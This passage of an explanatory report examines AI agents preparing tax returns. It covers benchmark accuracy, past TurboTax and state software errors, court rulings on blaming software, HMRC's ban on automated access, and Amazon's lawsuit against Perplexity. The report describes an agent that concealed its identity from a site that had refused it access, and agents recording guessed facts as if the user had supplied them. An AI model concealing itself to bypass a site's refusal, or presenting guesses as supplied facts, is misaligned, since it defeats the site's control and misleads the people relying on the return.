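GPT-5 did much worse without the hand-coded rules. When it had to write the rules itself for each case, it got only 53 cases right and produced no usable answer for 34.

Jurayj and colleagues also estimated the cost of mistakes, counting overpaid tax, penalties for large underpayments, and $270, the average cost of filing, each time the system gave no answer. GPT-5 alone cost about $299 per case, slightly more than not using AI and paying $270 every time. With the hand-coded rules, the cost fell to about $16. The $299 estimate is very uncertain because a few large mistakes can dominate the average, but it shows how a system that is right three times out of four may still save no money.

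Coding tax rules by hand is slow, so Han and colleagues had models write the engine's code from the official forms and instructions. They ran each model's program on sample returns, had the model fix it wherever a figure came out wrong, and then tested it on returns the model had not seen. The table shows the share of returns for 2025 with every figure correct.

| Model | Model alone | Model with web search | Program, first draft | Program, after repair |
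|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% |

The last column shows results from the better of two repair methods. For both Claude models, this was an existing method in which the model debugs the whole program, rather than the one Han and colleagues designed. Judging by the percentages, the researchers seem to have scored the models on 50 returns and the programs on 40, so the comparison is not exact, but the gap between them is too wide for this difference to explain.

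Similarly, the 2025 paper *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* used IRS publications to set six programming tasks of increasing difficulty, from simple tax brackets to penalties on retirement withdrawals.

A program that passes every test can still contain errors. The returns that Han and colleagues used for the final test exercised only about 73% of the program's branches, the points where it chooses between rules. The researchers also compared 50 fields of Opus 5.5's program with a reference program and found that seven could give different results. Opus 5.5's program was wrong in six of them. In the seventh, the reference program was wrong because it gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 amount where the instructions say $200,000.

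An engine also repeats a mistake in every return that uses the faulty calculation. One program written by GPT-5.5 miscalculated the refund line, so every return with a refund due was wrong. Commercial tax software has had similar bugs. But a shared error is easier to find than thousands of different ones, and the engine's maker can correct it in one place. Dividing the work this way would also make it easier to tell who was at fault, since the taxpayer or the agent supplies the facts and the maker is responsible for the calculations.

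### What the tax companies say

Intuit favours this design. Keela Robison, who oversees AI at TurboTax, told Money (2026) in February that the company had tested leading models and found them too inaccurate to replace its engine. The models confused tax years and deadlines, got newly created tax benefits wrong, and made calculation errors even after training on the relevant law.

Intuit has a commercial interest in this conclusion because its engine is a large part of what it sells and would be hard for a rival to copy. Column Tax, the company behind TaxCalcBench, also sells an engine, which it used to verify the correct answers for its test. The newer tax company april sells one too. Its founder, Ben Borodach, objects that language models may give a different answer each time and that nobody can audit how they reached it.

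The academic results support the companies' main point that code calculates tax more reliably than a model does alone. They give less support to the idea that only an established company can supply the code. Borodach told Money that april's own AI tool helped turn tax law into software about 20 times as fast as people working alone. If Han and colleagues' results hold up on more complicated returns, engines will become much cheaper to build, and Intuit's advantage will shrink.

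A calculation engine can't supply a missing fact or correct a misunderstood one. Vals AI gave its agents a calculator and a tool for looking up the law, and the agents did best on questions about numbers. Identifying and preparing the forms a company must file was among the hardest tasks. For individuals, DAPLab could measure errors caused by missing or misunderstood facts directly, because its rules are a calculation engine. An agent could question the simulated taxpayer and leave the calculation to the rules, so any remaining errors would come from facts the agent missed or misunderstood.

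### Real taxpayers and human preparers

The simulated taxpayer is a demanding test of whether an agent asks questions, but real taxpayers may also forget a bank account, lose a receipt or answer a question they have misunderstood. An agent needs to notice when an answer doesn't fit the documents, and a high score on TaxLab doesn't show that it will.

*Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* reports an experiment in which 645 households in Dallas County, Texas, received online help with appealing their property tax, and a random half also got an AI chatbot. The experiment measured how people behaved, not whether an agent could complete a return correctly.

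TaxLab also leaves out state returns, although 42 states and Washington, D.C. tax income. An error on the federal return can carry over to the state one, and each state adds its own rules. None of the test results here show how often an agent gets both returns right. The tests also end before the taxpayer signs and files.

Whether 64% is good enough depends partly on how often human preparers get every key field right. Published figures for their accuracy vary widely. A 2025 IRS review of returns prepared by volunteers in its free tax-help programmes found 127 of 133 accurate, or an estimated 95.77% after weighting. But government auditors who visited volunteer sites anonymously in 2013 got a correct return only 20 times out of 39, according to Accounting Today's *IRS Volunteer Tax Prep Sites Have Accuracy Problems*. In 2012, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) had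 warned in *Ensuring the Quality Review Process Is Consistently Followed Remains a Problem* that the IRS's own reviews might not be reliable.

Paid preparers did worse in the same kind of test. In 2014, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, posed as taxpayers and visited 19 preparers. Only two calculated the right refund, according to GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers*. The other refunds ranged from $52 too low to $3,718 too high, and in 12 of the 19 visits the preparer left out income such as cash tips. GAO warns that little can be concluded about preparers in general from such a small sample. WICPA's *Uncredentialed tax preparer errors included fictitious deductions, review shows* (2026) describes a more recent investigation in which mystery shoppers visited preparers without professional credentials in six states and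 also found many basic errors.

The closest thing to a national error rate comes from IRS data for 2006 to 2009. Pew Charitable Trusts' *GAO Paid Tax Preparers More Likely to Err Than You* (2014) reports that 60% of returns by paid preparers contained errors, compared with 50% of self-prepared returns. People with complicated taxes are more likely to pay for help, so the difference doesn't mean that hiring a preparer makes a return worse.

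The 60% error rate for human preparers is not comparable with the 36% of TaxLab cases in which Opus 5.5 made an error, so the two figures don't show that the agent is better. The human rate is more than fifteen years old and comes from real returns, which auditors could check against evidence the preparer may never have seen. The agent worked on invented cases with a taxpayer who always told the truth when asked. A fair comparison would give human preparers the same 55 cases, with the same facts held back. DAPLab plans to release the cases and scoring scripts, so other researchers could run it.

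## Errors in tax software: who found them, who corrected them and who paid

TaxLab's cases end when the agent hands over a finished return. If a taxpayer files a wrong return, somebody has to notice the error, find the other returns that have it, and correct them all. There is almost no public record of this happening with AI agents, but it is well documented for conventional tax software. The errors came from Intuit's software in Minnesota and Oregon, and from the state in New York, where the software was correct.

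### Minnesota, 2013

In late February 2013, Intuit told Minnesota's revenue department that it was holding back about 11,000 returns until it had updated its software for changes in federal tax law. Taxpayers then complained to the state about mistakes in returns they had already completed, according to the Star Tribune's *Minnesota says TurboTax should be safe again after bugs fixed* (2013). Minnesotans could direct $5 to a political party on their return, and the software had named the wrong party for some of them. For taxpayers with several dependents, it had also reported education costs for only the first.

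On 8 March the Minnesota Department of Revenue advised people not to file with any Intuit product (*Important Notice for Taxpayers Using Intuit Products*, 2013). It threatened to stop processing returns from those products if Intuit did not correct the problems immediately.

Three days later, the Minnesota Department of Revenue (2013) published a list of 13 faults, which it said affected about 14,000 taxpayers. Intuit put the number at about 10,000 customers. Both counts could be right because some customers had prepared several returns, as MPR News' *Minn. finds more TurboTax problems* explains.

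The state's list also set out who would correct each fault. For five, Intuit would tell the state which returns were affected, and the state would correct them. For two more, one of which had merged the first and last names of childcare providers, the state would review the returns itself. Taxpayers had to file amended returns to correct the other six. Five of those concerned businesses and trusts, and the sixth was a miscalculated credit for married couples.

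How a fault was corrected roughly followed its type. In four of the five faults that the state corrected from Intuit's lists, the software had the right information but sent it incorrectly. For instance, it sent a negative income as a positive one. Most of the faults that required an amended return were errors in the calculation itself.

The state could correct miscalculated property tax refunds for people who had filed electronically, but those who had filed on paper had to amend their claims themselves. Officials later encouraged everyone to file electronically because software errors would be easier to spot and correct, according to MPR News' *State gives all clear for TurboTax users* (2013).

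Intuit promised to refund affected customers' fees in full and to pay for preparing amended returns. The state paid for its own reviews and tests, and taxpayers faced delayed refunds. Some also had to answer a letter or bill caused by the software. Intuit released its last fixes on 11 March, and by 19 March the state had tested them and was satisfied.

### Oregon, 2024

The Oregon error was harder to notice because its only sign was a higher tax bill. More people have taken the federal standard deduction instead of itemising since Congress raised it in 2018, but some Oregonians still save money by itemising on their state return. TurboTax gave some of them the standard deduction on both returns.

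Customers were discussing the problem on TurboTax's forum in March. At the start of April, an employee of Oregon's revenue department ran into it while preparing a relative's taxes, and the state told Intuit at once. Intuit replied that it could not replicate the error. It acknowledged the problem on 25 April, ten days after the filing deadline, after the state and The Oregonian asked again, according to the Bend Bulletin's *TurboTax error shrinks refunds for some Oregon income tax filers* (2024).

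Chuck Bradford, a retiree, caught the error in Intuit's tax software before he filed, when he compared his return with the previous year's and saw that his deductions had fallen. He found that a box he had not ticked was selected, which made the software use the standard deduction even if itemising would save him more. Unticking it saved him $700, but he found no clear way to report the bug to Intuit.

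Oregon could not work out who else had overpaid. People who take the standard deduction don't tell the state what costs they could have itemised, so the returns of those who had overpaid looked the same as those of people who had chosen it correctly. Only Intuit could supply a number. Jefferson Public Radio's *Some 12,000 Oregonians might be getting thousands of dollars in refunds* reports that the company first said few people were affected but eventually counted more than 12,000.

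Intuit began notifying these customers on 6 May. *TurboTax Promises Refunds to Oregon Filers Whose Returns It Bungled* (Rogoway, 2024) reports that the company's instructions for amending a return had 28 steps for the online product and 23 for the desktop version. Customers then had to print the amended return and either deliver it to the state on paper or type the figures into the state's filing website. The Oregon Department of Revenue's *Taxpayers affected by TurboTax error can file amended state return* warned that some amended returns could take up to six months to process. Taxpayers had three years to file an amended return.

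People who amended their returns would get the overpaid tax back from the state, and Intuit did not charge for the amendment. Intuit also promised to refund online customers the full price of the product and desktop customers $60. Nearly all those affected had used the desktop version, so the refunds would have cost Intuit around $720,000 if everyone had claimed. Rogoway reports that Intuit did not estimate how much tax its customers had overpaid.

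Intuit advertised a "Maximum Refund Guarantee" for TurboTax. If a customer got a larger refund or a smaller tax bill by another method, Intuit would refund only the price of the software. Wyden (2024), an Oregon senator who then chaired the Senate Finance Committee, quoted these terms in a letter to the company. Under the guarantee, a customer who lost $700 and never amended their return would at best have recovered the purchase price. The same guarantee would give users of a free chatbot nothing. Wyden also warned that many people would never discover the overpayment unless Intuit told them.

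A later TurboTax help page, *How do I amend my 2024 Oregon state tax return*, covers a different error, in a subtraction for foreign income. It again tells customers to print, sign and mail an amended return.

### New York, 2026

New York's error came from a typing mistake in a table used to calculate tax. It affected about 52,000 people, all married couples filing jointly or surviving spouses with adjusted gross incomes between $107,650 and $161,550. *Tax Returns, Refunds for Thousands of New Yorkers Impacted by Typo* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that the state discovered the mistake in the third week of February. Market Realist's *NY Tax Refund Typo Leaves Thousands With Reduced Refunds, or Owing More* adds that the state fixed the table at the start of March. Press reports call it a withholding table, but Drake Software's notice to tax preparers, *Form Availability and Tax Changes*, connects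 the error to a worksheet for computing the tax itself.

Before the correction, the state blamed taxpayers in its letters. In *Is Turbotax calculating NY state tax correctly?*, a post on Intuit's forum, MH1776 described a notice that put the tax at $7,911 instead of $7,839 and attributed the difference to a "computational error" on the return. Everything else matched, so the filer suspected TurboTax. An Intuit employee prepared a test return, found that the software agreed with the state's published tables, and suggested a claim under Intuit's accuracy guarantee.

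Another filer in the same discussion had lost $71 of a $363 refund and couldn't reach the state by phone. The state restored the $71 in a second notice, dated 19 March. It reprocessed all the affected returns and sent corrected notices, and nobody had to amend a return or apply for anything.

New York could do this because it had made the error itself and already had each filer's taxable income and filing status. It only had to redo the calculation with the right table. To do the same, Oregon would have needed deductions that taxpayers had never sent it.

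The state paid for the reprocessing, but taxpayers waited some weeks for their money, and some spent hours looking for a mistake they hadn't made. With only about $70 at stake, it would have been tempting just to pay. Some Michigan taxpayers did pay false demands from their state in 2026, according to lawmakers cited in *Michigan Treasury Officials Grilled About Tax Error Affecting 27,000 Filers* (LeBlanc, 2026).

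### The 20% penalty

If a software error makes a federal tax bill too low, the taxpayer owes the unpaid tax, interest and possibly a penalty. The accuracy-related penalty is 20% of the part of the underpayment that results from negligence or disregard of the rules, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Tax Court Penalizes ‘Pretty Sophisticated’ Taxpayer*.

The penalty can also apply just because the understatement is large. For an individual, this means more than $5,000 or 10% of the correct tax, whichever is greater, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS did not concede taxpayer's self-employment tax liability*. Someone who owed $30,000 but reported $24,000 would be over the limit, and the penalty on the missing $6,000 would be $1,200.

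The IRS must first produce evidence that the penalty applies. The taxpayer can then avoid it by proving "reasonable cause" and good faith. Courts decide this case by case, considering the taxpayer's experience, knowledge and education. The most important factor is usually how much effort the taxpayer made to work out the right tax. The tax remains due even if the defence succeeds.

### Why "the software did it" usually fails

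The Tax Court, which hears disputes between taxpayers and the IRS, held in *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000) that tax software is only as good as the information a person enters. Judges have repeated this ever since to taxpayers who blame their software.

Ms. Lam, a taxpayer, deducted losses on a property where her father lived rent-free and put trading losses on the wrong schedule. She compared herself to Timothy Geithner, the Treasury secretary, who had blamed tax software for underpaying his own taxes. According to TaxProf Blog's *Tax Court Rejects “Geithner Defense”* (2010), the court accepted that her mistakes were honest but upheld the penalty. She had misused the software and had not consulted a professional or looked at the IRS website.

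In 2011, a court lifted a $1,859 penalty against Kurt Olsen, a government patent attorney, according to The Progressive Accountant's *Man Blaming TurboTax Beats IRS*. His wife had received income from a trust, and he bought a more advanced version of his software because he had never handled the tax document involved. He entered the trust's name and tax number correctly but copied other details wrongly, and the program's error check did not catch the mistake. The return understated the couple's tax by $9,297.

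Olsen made the data-entry mistake himself, although the press presented his case as a win for people who blame TurboTax. He won because he showed that the mistake was isolated and that he had taken care, including by paying for better software. The court also thought his security clearance gave him a reason to report his taxes correctly. Other taxpayers can't use the decision as a precedent, because it was a summary opinion.

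Robert and Ronda Morales each claimed an $8,000 credit for first-time homebuyers. Buyers qualified only if they had not owned a main home in the three years before the purchase, and the couple had sold their old home about six weeks too late. They blamed TurboTax, but Judge Kroupa upheld a $1,600 penalty against each of them in *Morales v. Comm'r* (2012).

The Moraleses had not given the court TurboTax's instructions or the answers they had entered, so the judge could not tell whether the software had asked the wrong question or the couple had given a wrong answer. She thought user error was more likely. In a footnote, she left open whether a taxpayer who proved a programming flaw or a mistaken instruction could avoid the penalty.

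Even proof of a software flaw might not spare taxpayers a penalty if the result was plainly absurd. In *Busch v. Commissioner*, a couple typed $21,201.25 of mortgage interest into software that, by their account, didn't accept cents. It recorded $2,120,125. According to Procedurally Taxing, a tax law blog, the court was sympathetic about the typing but said their real mistake was failing to review the return, where the figure stuck out "like a sore thumb". They had to pay the penalty.

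A business made a more serious attempt to blame software in *Dealers Auto Auction* (2025), which concerned a separate penalty with its own reasonable-cause defence. The company had bought a program to help it report large cash payments, but many reports never reached the IRS, and it faced $118,140 in penalties. The IRS argued that a software failure could never be an excuse. The court rejected that argument, according to the law firm Gray Reed's article *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (2025), but the company still lost.

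The LLC had no evidence of how it had installed the program or trained its staff. Its reports had fallen from 212 in 2014 to 116 in 2016, and it could not explain why it had thought this reasonable. The Journal of Accountancy's *LLC lacks reasonable cause for information reporting failures* points out that it also did not show that employees had entered the data correctly.

Judging by these decisions, a taxpayer blaming software would need to show that they entered the right facts, that the program or its instructions turned those facts into a wrong figure, and that a sensible person reviewing the return would have missed the error. Most people keep only the finished return, which proves none of this. An official list of faults like Minnesota's would help a good deal, but the taxpayer would still have to show that a listed fault affected their own return.

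*The TurboTax Defense* (Mock and Shurtz, 2014) argued that the courts had missed a chance to say when taxpayers are justified in relying on software, and that the Treasury should write detailed rules. Such rules would be fairer than leaving each taxpayer to guess what evidence a judge will want.

### Who signs the return

A person who prepares their own return signs it under penalties of perjury, but the software company does not sign. A paid preparer signs too, but the taxpayer remains accountable for every item, according to RealClearMarkets' *Why Taxpayers Shouldn't Rely Exclusively On AI* (2026).

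A taxpayer who gives a preparer all the necessary information can generally rely on the preparer's work and avoid the penalty for errors in it. Procedurally Taxing notes that the taxpayer must still read the return and catch obvious mistakes.

Someone who uses a consumer agent is probably in the same position as a TurboTax user, since nobody else signs the return. This seems harsh when the agent has done a preparer's work by interviewing the user, reading the documents and choosing the deductions. But a professional who signs also risks penalties and a damaged practice, which gives the client some reason to trust the return. An AI company could give its users a similar reason by having a qualified person review and sign each return, though this would cost more.

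### Official statements on relying on AI

No court appears to have decided whether relying on an AI system can excuse an error in a tax return. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an organisation within the IRS that helps taxpayers, warned people not to rely solely on AI-generated tax advice and said they were ultimately responsible for their returns. It cited an informal test by The Washington Post, in which two tax companies' chatbots gave wrong or irrelevant answers to up to half of 16 complex questions.

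In *IRS Waives Penalties For Reasonable Cause—Not For AI Tax Research*, tax lawyer Wood (2026) interprets the IRS's position as being that relying on AI advice is unlikely to count as reasonable unless a tax professional has checked it. That is a useful warning, but a judge would still have to consider all the circumstances. Olsen's case suggests that a taxpayer who checked the agent's answers against IRS instructions and kept a record of the checks would have a better argument than one who accepted the answers unchecked.

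On 24 June 2026, the IRS's Office of Professional Responsibility also issued guidelines on how tax professionals should use generative AI, according to *IRS Sets Introductory Guidelines on AI Use for Tax Professionals* (Bramwell, 2026). Gray Reed asks whether a client can still rely on an accountant who relied on AI, a question that may reach the courts sooner than one about consumer agents.

In *Clinco* (2026), a brief filed in the Tax Court cited cases that did not exist, an error that the Journal of Accountancy's *A recipe for sanctions* attributes to AI. Judge Holmes warned that filing such a brief invites sanctions, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Legal Hallucinations and Evidentiary Failures*. The ruling concerns what someone may submit to a court, so it gives little guidance on a wrong figure in a return.

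It is also unclear how responsibility divides between the companies and their users. The Bloomberg Government opinion article *IRS Standards on AI and Tax Preparation Would Protect Businesses* (2026) accuses accounting software firms of promoting AI tools while passing liability to clients, and calls for federal guidance. Someone who once headed the IRS argues in The Tax Adviser's *A risk framework for AI use in tax administration and preparation* that the law is unclear on how responsibility divides between a preparer who signs a return and the company that supplied the AI.

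### How an agent's errors would differ

Errors by AI agents will probably be harder to trace than errors in tax software. This is an inference from how the systems work, since no tax authority seems to have published a comparable case involving an agent.

Conventional software makes the same error whenever the same conditions arise, so Intuit could identify the affected customers once it understood the Oregon bug. An AI agent's errors may vary from case to case. It may misread one person's document, fail to ask another about a bank account and guess a third person's filing status. It may also get a case wrong the first time and right the second.

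The faults in Minnesota affected 14,000 of just over a million returns. If an agent prepared a million returns and made unrelated mistakes on 14,000 of them, the company would have no common fault to search for and might have to recheck every return to find the mistakes.

A model that has learned an out-of-date deduction limit could also apply it for thousands of people, and models that do badly on a particular issue in tests such as TaxLab will probably do badly on it for real customers. A company could start with the returns that involved that issue, but it would have to check each one, because the agent would have got some of them right.

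Such errors would also be harder to notice. In Oregon, several people met the same bug, compared notes and reported it, and Intuit still could not replicate it at first. If each user of an agent has a different problem, one user's forum post won't help the others much. A company that fails to reproduce an agent's mistake learns little from the attempt, because the agent may have answered differently the second time.

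Automatic checks by tax authorities would catch some of these errors, because they can recalculate the tax from the figures on a return or compare reported income with what employers and banks report. They are much less likely to catch a deduction that the agent never claimed. Errors that cost the taxpayer money may therefore last longest. That could have happened in Oregon if a state employee had not happened to prepare a relative's return.

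Minnesota's remedy would also be weaker against AI agents. The state could warn people against using named products and threaten to stop processing returns filed with them. If an agent fills in a return on an official website through the taxpayer's own account, the state may not know which returns to stop.

### Records that would make correction possible

An agent's maker could make up for much of this by keeping better records than conventional tax software needs, and the cases suggest what those records should contain.

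| Record | What it would allow |
|---|---|
| The user's documents and answers, as supplied | A taxpayer could prove that they gave the right facts, which the Moraleses could not do |
| Facts the agent assumed, and options it rejected | A reviewer could find a missed deduction like those in Oregon |
| The versions of the model, its instructions and any calculation engine | The company could list every return that a known fault might affect |
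| The exact filing that the agency received | The company could find faults in transmission like those in Minnesota |
| What the user saw and approved | A court could judge whether a careful review would have caught the error |

The second row matters most for agents because a guess on a finished return looks just like the user's own answer, as it did on the SNAP forms in Propel's test. If the agent labels each figure with where it came from, the company can search for the guesses later.

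The agent has to save what it did at the time. Recording the model version alone would not be enough, because the same version may produce a different answer when run again, and companies retire old models. With the original facts on file, the company could also run them through a tax engine and compare the result with the return. Rechecking a million returns this way would be much cheaper than asking people to read them, although it would not reveal a fact that the agent had never asked for.

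These records would contain Social Security numbers, incomes and family details, so a large central store of them would attract thieves. The user could keep the full record while the company keeps a short index of which software version prepared each return, which tax issues it involved and how to reach the user. The company could then warn the affected users about a fault, and they could supply the details needed to correct it. Both would have to keep their part for at least as long as the taxpayer can amend the return, which is three years in Oregon.

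## The British tax authority's ban on shared sign-ins and automation

A tax authority can ask a company for records like these only if it knows that the company's software prepared the return. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, lets software file through its official interfaces but forbids it to sign in as the taxpayer. HMRC (2026) set out these rules on 27 May 2026 in a policy paper, *Use of HMRC sign-in details, automation and accessing HMRC's web services*. On the page that introduces it, HMRC (2026) says the paper clarifies existing policy and adds no new terms.

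### What HMRC forbids

HMRC forbids sharing the sign-in details for an HMRC account for any purpose, asking for them, or using someone else's. Staff may still use their own organisation's account for its business. If a product has its own sign-in page where customers enter their HMRC details, HMRC treats that as sharing. It has found several such products on the market.

HMRC separately bars automation tools from entering data into or navigating Government Gateway, the sign-in system for its online services. It defines these tools as "software designed to simulate human interaction". Its examples are browser automation, screen scraping (copying data off web pages), scripted sign-in and robotic process automation (software that repeats a set routine of clicks and keystrokes). The ban applies even if the software only reads the pages.

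The paper never mentions AI, and HMRC seems to have had accountancy firms and their suppliers in mind. But the policy also applies to individuals, and a browser agent fits the definition. Suppose a self-employed plumber signs in to her tax account on her own laptop and tells an agent to find out what she owes. She has kept her password to herself, so she probably hasn't broken the rule on sharing, but she has broken the rule on automation because the agent clicks through the pages for her. The general rule against navigating the system applies whether or not the agent signs in, so the fact that she signed in herself would be a weak defence, even though one sentence describes the banned tools as "signing in and simulating user behaviour".

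HMRC makes an exception for tools that help people sign in to their own accounts, such as a browser that saves passwords, but the exception covers only the sign-in.

| What the plumber does | HMRC's position |
|---|---|
| Lets a password manager on her laptop fill in her sign-in details | Permitted |
| Types her HMRC password into an AI product's own sign-in page | Forbidden, as sharing |
| Signs in herself, then lets a browser agent read or fill in the pages | Forbidden, as automation |
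| Signs in with HMRC and consents to tax software using an official interface | Permitted |
| Asks a chatbot for advice and types everything in herself | Outside the policy |

If HMRC detects unsafe access, it may block the account. HMRC acknowledges that this could disrupt filing and put taxpayers at risk of penalties, so the plumber could be penalised for filing late because she used a tool she thought was harmless. An adviser who shares sign-in details also breaches HMRC's standard of conduct for advisers, and HMRC decides case by case whether to act. For software makers, HMRC says only that it will take "appropriate action".

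### The permitted routes

A taxpayer who wants a human adviser to deal with HMRC has to appoint the adviser through HMRC's process. The adviser then signs in to a separate account, called an Agent Services Account ("agent" is HMRC's word for a human adviser), and may see only the data of clients who have authorized the adviser. Because the adviser uses a separate sign-in, HMRC can tell the adviser's actions from the client's.

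Software can connect to HMRC through its official application programming interfaces (APIs). If an API needs the taxpayer's permission, she signs in directly with HMRC and consents, and HMRC gives the software a token to use instead of her password. Third-party software submitted about 90% of returns in 2024 to 2025, according to *Strengthening standards for software that integrates with HMRC* (HMRC, 2026).

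The May paper doesn't stop an AI company from building a consumer agent that files through an API. The company would have to accept terms on security, fraud prevention and customer authorization, and HMRC could cut off its access for breaking them. The plumber's agent could also prepare her figures in commercial tax software, which would then file them through the API. HMRC would know which tax program sent the return, but not necessarily that an agent had filled it in.

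The APIs don't cover everything, though. Ross Martin, a publisher of tax information, reports that many accountancy firms use automated tools to log in to their own Agent Services Accounts and copy client data into a single dashboard. These firms have their clients' authorization and use their own sign-in details, but may be breaking the automation rule. HMRC accepts that some of these workarounds exist because it has offered no secure alternative. In May it said it was considering how safe automation should work and would provide "greater clarity later this year".

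### Standards for AI in tax software

HMRC's *Guidelines for using generative artificial intelligence if you’re a software developer*, dated 28 January 2026, set out expectations for permitted commercial software that uses generative AI to help people submit returns or other information. Developers should make sure users know that a product uses AI, what its limits are and which sources its answers rest on. The sources should be legislation, established case law and official guidance, and developers should keep them up to date. The software should prompt users to check results, let them correct errors, flag complicated questions that may need a qualified adviser, and remind users that they are responsible for the accuracy of their return.

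Some of HMRC's expectations are hard to meet. It expects developers to ensure that all outputs "fully comply with legal requirements", but the best agent on the American TaxLab test got every key field right in only 64% of cases. The guidance does not specify a penalty for falling short or offer approval for products that succeed, so it gives taxpayers little help in choosing between AI tax products beyond a list of questions to ask.

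HMRC plans stricter standards for all software that uses its APIs, though none are enforceable yet. Several of the proposals would help with the problems that Minnesota and Oregon had with TurboTax. Software makers would test calculations against current law before release, keep audit trails of what users and the software did, report significant problems to HMRC promptly and correct errors quickly. HMRC is also considering what to expect of software companies' senior leaders. It planned to draft the standards with the industry during 2026, test them into early 2027 and refine them in mid to late 2027.

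The standards will not cover software that doesn't use the APIs. A browser agent is therefore subject to the ban but not to any quality standard, and no official rule requires its maker to keep an audit trail or report faults.

### How well founded the ban is

The case for the rule against sharing sign-in details is strong. A shared password puts no limits on what an agent or a helper can do, and a company that collects thousands of passwords is a target for thieves. If three parties use one sign-in and somebody changes the bank details for a refund, HMRC can't easily tell who did it, and the taxpayer may struggle to prove that she didn't.

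The reasons for the ban apply less well to an agent that runs on a taxpayer's own laptop, never sees her password and only reads a balance. The agent may still misread the page or send its contents to the company that runs the model, and HMRC can't check whether it does either. HMRC says that automated practices differ widely in design, purpose and risk, but it applies the same ban to this agent as to a service that stores passwords and files returns in bulk.

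The ban also takes help away from people who find the website hardest to use. A man who can't manage the forms isn't allowed to give his daughter his password, and must have HMRC appoint her instead. If he has nobody to appoint, an AI agent might be the only help he can afford, but HMRC doesn't describe any way for him to authorize one to use the website. Read literally, the definition could cover voice-control software that clicks and types for someone who can't use a mouse, though HMRC surely doesn't intend that.

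Enforcement is another weakness. HMRC will most easily detect the agents that identify themselves, so the ban may mostly deter the more careful developers.

Professional bodies appear to have commented more on HMRC's plans for AI and software than on the ban itself. *HMRC sets expectations for AI in tax software* (2026), from ICAEW, the institute for chartered accountants in England and Wales, finds that HMRC's January expectations broadly match guidance for advisers that seven professional bodies, including ICAEW, issued the same month. *HMRC gives guidance to software developers on the use of AI*, from ICAS, the Scottish institute, also presents the two sets of guidance together. ICAEW has been less satisfied with HMRC's service to advisers, and in July it published an article headed *HMRC making slow progress in tackling agents’ pain points*. On the ban, Ross Martin advises firms to ask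 suppliers whether their software collects sign-in details or scrapes pages, because a blocked account would stop the firms filing for clients.

The fairest solution would be to keep the rule on passwords and extend the token system, so that a taxpayer could let an agent read her balance but not file. HMRC will have a chance to rethink the automation rule anyway, because it is in Government Gateway's terms and GOV.UK One Login is to replace that sign-in system in the long term, according to ICAEW's *NAO report on HMRC*.

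### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

The plumber has agreed to let her agent use HMRC's website, but HMRC has not. An American lawsuit over online shopping involves a similar conflict.

In 2025, the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive beforehand that it would not allow this. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently and of intruding covertly on the site (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Much of the dispute concerned the user-agent string, a label that a browser sends to a website. Perplexity chose not to use this label to identify its agent, which Amazon could then have blocked.

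Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon could draw on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case in which the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that a site's owner may revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their passwords with it (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). In March 2026 a trial judge called the question close but issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's.

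The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) wrote for the court that Perplexity probably had not "accessed" Amazon's computers. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The law punishes "whoever" gains unauthorized access, which means a person or a company. The court considered the Assistant a tool, so it treated the user as the one who accessed the site.

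At the hearing in June, one of the judges suggested a different analogy, that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", according to Stockopedia. If the court had adopted this analogy, users might have been in trouble too. Smith warned that Amazon's reading could expose them to criminal charges for helping Perplexity get access. EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision partly because of this risk to users.

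Perplexity won without the court deciding whether a user's consent outweighs a site owner's refusal. The judges concluded that there was probably no "access" by Perplexity, so they did not have to decide whether it was authorized. *Power Ventures* remains good law. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) distinguishes that case from Comet's because the company's own systems caused the messages to go out on Facebook. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) concludes that makers of agents should avoid direct connections between their own computers and other people's websites. Courts could therefore treat an agent whose browser runs on its maker's servers differently from one that runs on the user's laptop, though the user would hardly notice the difference.

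Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case then returned to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon had also just blocked Meta's agent, Muse, with a notice to customers that they had agreed to terms forbidding unauthorized agents.

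### What the ruling could mean for public websites

The August decision binds federal trial courts only in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers, and it concerns a temporary order on a limited set of facts. But its reasoning doesn't depend on Amazon being a shop. The CFAA also protects government computers, so if a California agency sued the maker of a similar browser agent for hacking, the maker could argue that the applicant, not the company, had accessed the site.

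That would not oblige the agency to give the agent access. Smith noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, and HMRC's ban also rests on terms of service. An agency could adopt the same terms as HMRC, or block agents it detects. The decision has no force in Britain, and a British court that found it persuasive could still leave HMRC's policy unchanged.

The ruling makes the citizen less likely to be an accomplice to hacking, but it does so by treating the agent's visit as her own. An agency could use the same reasoning to hold her to whatever the agent entered on the form. The court did leave open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions in other ways, such as for harm caused by negligence.

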